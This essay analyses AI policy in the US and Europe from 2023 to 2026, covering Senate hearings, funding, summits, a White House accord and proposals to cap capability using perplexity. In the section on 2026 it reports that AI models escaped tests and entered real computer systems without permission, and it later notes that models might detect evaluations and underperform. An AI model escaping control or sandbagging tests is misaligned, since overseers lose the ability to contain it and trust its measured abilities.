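Between 2023 and 2026, American and European AI policy moved from alarm to enthusiasm, and then partly back. Comparing each change with what AI could do at the time gives the most direct evidence about safety priorities. But elections, lobbying and rivalry with China also shaped policy, so a decision that followed a claim about AI capabilities didn't necessarily result from it.

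### What senators heard

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on how to oversee AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses kept telling senators that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Many senators repeated these ideas.

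Some lawmakers dropped the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools could one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but said its current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." Altman's more cautious version has held up better. AI has since made discoveries, most clearly in mathematics, but it hasn't cured cancer.

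The witnesses who worried about AI made large claims too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, estimated that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the US stock market and notes that Russell didn't explain the estimate at the hearing.

Some senators who believed AI was powerful also believed that Congress couldn't slow it down. Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI could be only a couple of years away, which was too early, but he also said he didn't think a pause was going to happen. He compared AI development to a gold rush. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

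Leach concludes that promises of future benefits drew senators' attention away from present harms, such as scams aimed at older people and pollution from data centers. If Leach is right, exaggerated claims about AI's benefits distracted senators the most, whereas the usual argument blames talk of extinction.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Leach coded the hearings alone. He or she doesn't count how often each idea came up or connect the testimony to senators' later votes. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so senators did spend time on present harms. Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as both 16 and 21, so industry made up either almost two thirds or almost half of them. Leach also describes AI models as copying existing human work, which is hard to reconcile with the new proofs of 2026.

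### Whether extinction crowded out present harms

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that government officials' focus on catastrophe has created a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. They reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and unreliable performance.

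The review shows that researchers wrote a lot about present harms, but it doesn't measure how much attention governments gave them. As evidence of government attention, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite the 2023 agendas of Britain's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of seven large democracies.

The British summit fits their argument. Three of its four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers replied that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. That division is reasonable if those processes work, since a country can fix its own benefits software but needs other countries' help to stop a dangerous model from spreading across borders.

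The G7 process fits this pattern less well. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the G7 code of conduct asked companies to test for biological threats, but also to respect intellectual property.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is stronger evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction crowd out concern about present harms. He signed it five months after hundreds of AI researchers and executives had warned of extinction, yet its text, published on govinfo, says that AI has deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists privacy and job disruption among the order's other concerns. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections.

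An order doesn't guarantee results, however. President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of harm.

Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. An analysis of searches from January 2022 to late 2023 estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after controlling for general interest in AI. The table shows six of those topics. The numbers are in standard deviations, and the second column gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk.

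| Search topic | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Overall change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a group that fights biased AI | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

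Interest in existential risk seems to have slightly reduced searches for AI ethics and copyright, although searches for both rose overall. It seems to have increased searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and Bender, a leading critic of such fears. Perhaps journalists who covered the warnings also contacted the critics. The effect on searches for the other ten topics could have been zero.

These estimates hold only if nothing else moved the searches together. The analyst also works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. Still, the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about existential risk didn't reliably distract individual readers. But public searches may have little to do with how a legislature uses its time.

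### Where the money went

Grant records from the Ford and MacArthur foundations show no sign that, after spring 2023, fear of extinction drew money away from three groups that work on present harms. The foundations committed about $3.1 million to the groups in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000 a year.

Two foundations and three groups are a small sample, and the total hardly grew while public interest in AI rose sharply. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so a shift in donors' priorities might not have appeared until 2024 or later.

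| What the money is for | Amount | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups working on present harms | $3.3 million committed in 2023 | Omits other donors and groups, and most grants cover several years |
| A pledge by ten American philanthropies for work on present harms, 2023 | Over $200 million | They gave no timeline |
| The British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, 2023 | £100 million | Covers one government's first commitment, and not only research |
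| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to about $740 billion | Includes some projects unrelated to AI and omits other companies |

The British figure comes from Kraus. The companies' plans come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety research, because companies do much of it without publishing the cost and people disagree about what counts. Work that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, for example, could count as safety research or as ordinary product development. One large gift can also change any estimate substantially. According to a Politico report that Leach links to, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, had $665 million in cryptocurrency funds. That was more than three times the philanthropies' pledge, but it also pays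 for campaigning, and the institute didn't have to spend it in one year.

Safety funding is tiny compared with spending on AI itself. Even if the philanthropies spent their entire $200 million in a single year, the four companies would spend about 3,700 times as much. Both kinds of safety work could therefore grow a great deal without either taking money from the other.

This is a problem for the budget model, which assumes that harm from failure and harm from ability compete for the same money. The amounts above came from different sources, and they don't show money moving from one hazard to the other. The assumption is more realistic inside a single organization, whose staff can't work on everything. Britain's AI Safety Institute promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but when it became the AI Security Institute in 2025, it announced that it would no longer focus on bias. That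 is a clear case of one concern losing out within an institution, although by then fear of extinction no longer dominated the agenda.

### Three turns in policy

The table compares the main claim about AI at three moments with what has happened since and what governments did at the time.

| Year | Prominent claim | How it has held up | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Future AI could cause human extinction | Still untested, though AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected | The US issued a broad executive order, Britain held a safety summit, and both set up testing institutes |
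| 2025 | AI will bring prosperity, and superintelligence isn't imminent | AI use and revenue grew, but so did dangerous abilities | G7 leaders issued a statement without the word "safety," and Britain and the US removed it from their institutes' names |
| 2026 | Superhuman AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Hacking ability has jumped, but AI still does many ordinary tasks badly | The White House negotiated a voluntary accord with six companies |

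The alarm of 2023 was mostly about systems that didn't exist yet. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but they didn't. Governments did build some capacity to test AI, which proved useful in 2026, when critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied independent evidence about the model. Such testing is useful whether a company's claims are true or false.

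### The retreat of 2025

In June 2025 G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus reports that it didn't contain the word "safety". It dealt with economic growth, energy supplies and helping small businesses adopt AI. The main problems it described were the strain on power grids and the risk of missing out on the technology.

Other governments and organizations moved in the same direction. That February, France hosted the third in a series of AI summits, after Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. It called the meeting an "Action Summit" and emphasized economic opportunities. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticize "hand-wringing about safety," and the US and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them. NATO adopted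 a plan to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need.

Governments were retreating from safety while they expected a great deal from AI and feared falling behind other countries that would use it. Vance called AI one of the most promising technologies in generations. This retreat doesn't look like the complacency that critics of underclaiming fear.

The trend had exceptions. California passed 18 AI laws, Utah passed one on mental health chatbots, and several national institutes continued to test AI systems together. Calls for limits also grew stronger outside government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* records that in 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it.

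Kraus attributes part of the retreat to Trump's return to office. His administration disliked foreign rules on American technology companies and suspected that "AI safety" was often a cover for left-wing social policy. It also wanted to beat China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model good enough to cause a record fall in Nvidia's share price.

But the change in France began earlier. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French startup Mistral raised 105 million euros. One of its founders, Cédric O, a former minister in President Macron's government, warned that the law could kill the company. The timing is good evidence that commercial interests mattered, because France changed its position during a year of intense alarm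 about AI and well before Trump's election.

### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company promised that using it would be like chatting with a friend who had "PhD-level intelligence." Many users found it disappointing, and Gary Marcus called it overhyped.

Two White House advisers drew a much broader conclusion. David Sacks wrote on X that "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading companies' models performed about equally well. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

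AI was still improving, though Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead. METR estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate, task length doubles roughly every six months, which matched the existing trend.

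The model was disappointing only compared with what its makers and admirers had led people to expect. Overclaiming probably encouraged underclaiming here, because people who had been promised a leap treated ordinary fast progress as a failure. Anyone who concluded in August 2025 that the danger had passed would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview eight months later.

GPT-5's reception can't explain the retreat from safety, however, because most of it came earlier. The Paris summit took place six months before the model's release and the G7 summit two months before. The advisers may have used a disappointing product to defend a policy they already supported.

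### The return of urgency in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the pressure to compete made the companies' safety work inadequate, not that the work was fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

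Evan Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with Coxon, added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. That statement is more useful to a regulator than his estimate of the chance of extinction, which nobody can check, because a regulator could ask to see the plan.

Coxon's claims about capability were partly right. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power." Tests had already shown a jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution on the day he resigned. But "anything" and "any field" went well beyond the evidence. That autumn, the best models still couldn't do the work of Epoch AI's staff to the required standard.

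Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," and said it was up to developers to make their technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### Marketing or warning?

Like Jacobin, Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings are a sales pitch. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity. Marcus argues, more carefully, that even sincere warnings enrich the companies.

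In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave no evidence and that journalists repeated percentages without asking how anyone arrived at them. Jones fears that people will stop believing warnings about AI, and may come to see talk of extinction as a way to hide everyday harms. The complaint about journalists is fair. But Jones also counts loss of control among the predictions that haven't come true, even though two companies had admitted a few months earlier that their models escaped from testing. Those escapes were far from a catastrophe, but they were evidence that control can fail.

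Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt." According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested.

Some skeptics of the warnings about extinction still had serious concerns about AI. Three Spanish researchers discussed the warnings at a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Ramón López de Mántaras said the warnings were partly marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro saw no basis for claiming that humanity was on the brink of an existential risk, but he said AI had become capable and independent enough to make cybersecurity and the lack of regulation serious concerns. Nuria Oliver warned that existing systems can behave dangerously in ways nobody predicted.

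Barro could therefore support many of the same precautions as Coxon without accepting Coxon's forecast. Governments didn't need to settle the argument about extinction before adopting measures such as independent testing of hacking ability.

### The White House accord

On September 29, three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

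The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI." The official term now implies that even a simple chatbot has powers that nobody claims it has. Yet the accompanying policy was light, because the administration treated AI's power mainly as a reason to stay ahead.

People disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start." The accord mentions possible future laws, which leaves room for stricter rules. Reuters reported that in early December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Those steps are more testable than a promise to act responsibly, because anyone can check in January whether the companies have hired auditors.

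Coxon may have helped bring about the accord, but so may the escapes from testing, the mathematical breakthroughs and the approaching midterm elections. Several chief executives had also called for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to look responsible and the White House a reason to avoid frightening investors.

At the Paris summit in 2025, the US and Britain refused to sign a statement that other governments accepted, though all of them could read the same news about AI. Beliefs about capability can't fully explain that split, and differences in politics and commercial interests must account for at least part of it.

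### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has long argued that governments move too slowly to keep up with AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI could barely write a usable line of code four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the biggest AI developers. That is accurate, though the share of programming AI does doesn't measure productivity.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring the companies that build the most powerful AI to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this a "speed limit" on AI building AI, and reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. Amodei opposes a general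 pause.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios, Sacks called it "regulatory capture," which is when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors.

Suspicion of this kind isn't limited to the administration. In September the left-leaning magazine the New Republic published *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026). Noah wanted regulation and thought Trump was foolish to reject it, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

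The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford evaluators and risk assessments, while a startup may struggle to pay for them. If the government had to approve training, companies with good connections in Washington might get permission sooner. The waiting period, however, would mainly slow the leaders. If a company built a much stronger model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would stop each new model from helping with research for half that time, while a rival far behind would lose nothing. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by exempting small companies and choosing evaluators without the industry's help.

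The speed limit would also depend less on forecasts than most proposals do. It would apply often if AI began to improve itself rapidly, but seldom if progress slowed, because companies would then rarely have a much stronger model. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore support the rule as a precaution that would burden companies little.

Parekh reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may make Congress more open to such a law. But the law would have to define "much stronger," and companies have strong reasons to dispute the definition.

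### Limits based on measurements

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. As The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

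Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to the last of N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Suppose it gave three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. (Models actually predict pieces of words, and they divide text differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that.)

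The measure is easy to calculate, doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, and can detect small improvements that a test with right and wrong answers would miss. It would also let regulators stop relying on phrases like "PhD-level intelligence."

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A model can become far more useful by reasoning for longer, using other software or learning from trial and error, without predicting text any better. Models already predict ordinary text better than people do, so perplexity also can't show when AI passes human ability at other tasks.

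Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game. A limit would give companies a reason to want poor perplexity scores, and they could make a model worse at predicting the test passages while keeping its dangerous abilities. Kaplan thinks a limit would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for success, because this can improve a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. The limit might then change how companies build powerful AI without slowing them down much.

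Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, because his company competes with OpenAI and has its own proposal for pacing AI. His objection is still convincing, because an earlier threshold is already outdated. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that were more capable than any before them. A rule based on that number would not have covered them, because better methods now produce stronger models from the same amount of computing.

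Regulators could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a protected network. That would tie a limit more closely to the harm it is meant to prevent. But it would cost more and require new tests as models improved, and models that detect a test might perform below their ability.

Combining several measures would make gaming harder, because a company would have to keep all its scores low at once, but it would also cause more false alarms. If a limit applied whenever any one of five independent measures crossed its threshold, and each had a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, a harmless model would have about a 23% chance of triggering the limit. Regulators could reduce the harm from these mistakes by examining the model more closely first instead of banning it immediately.
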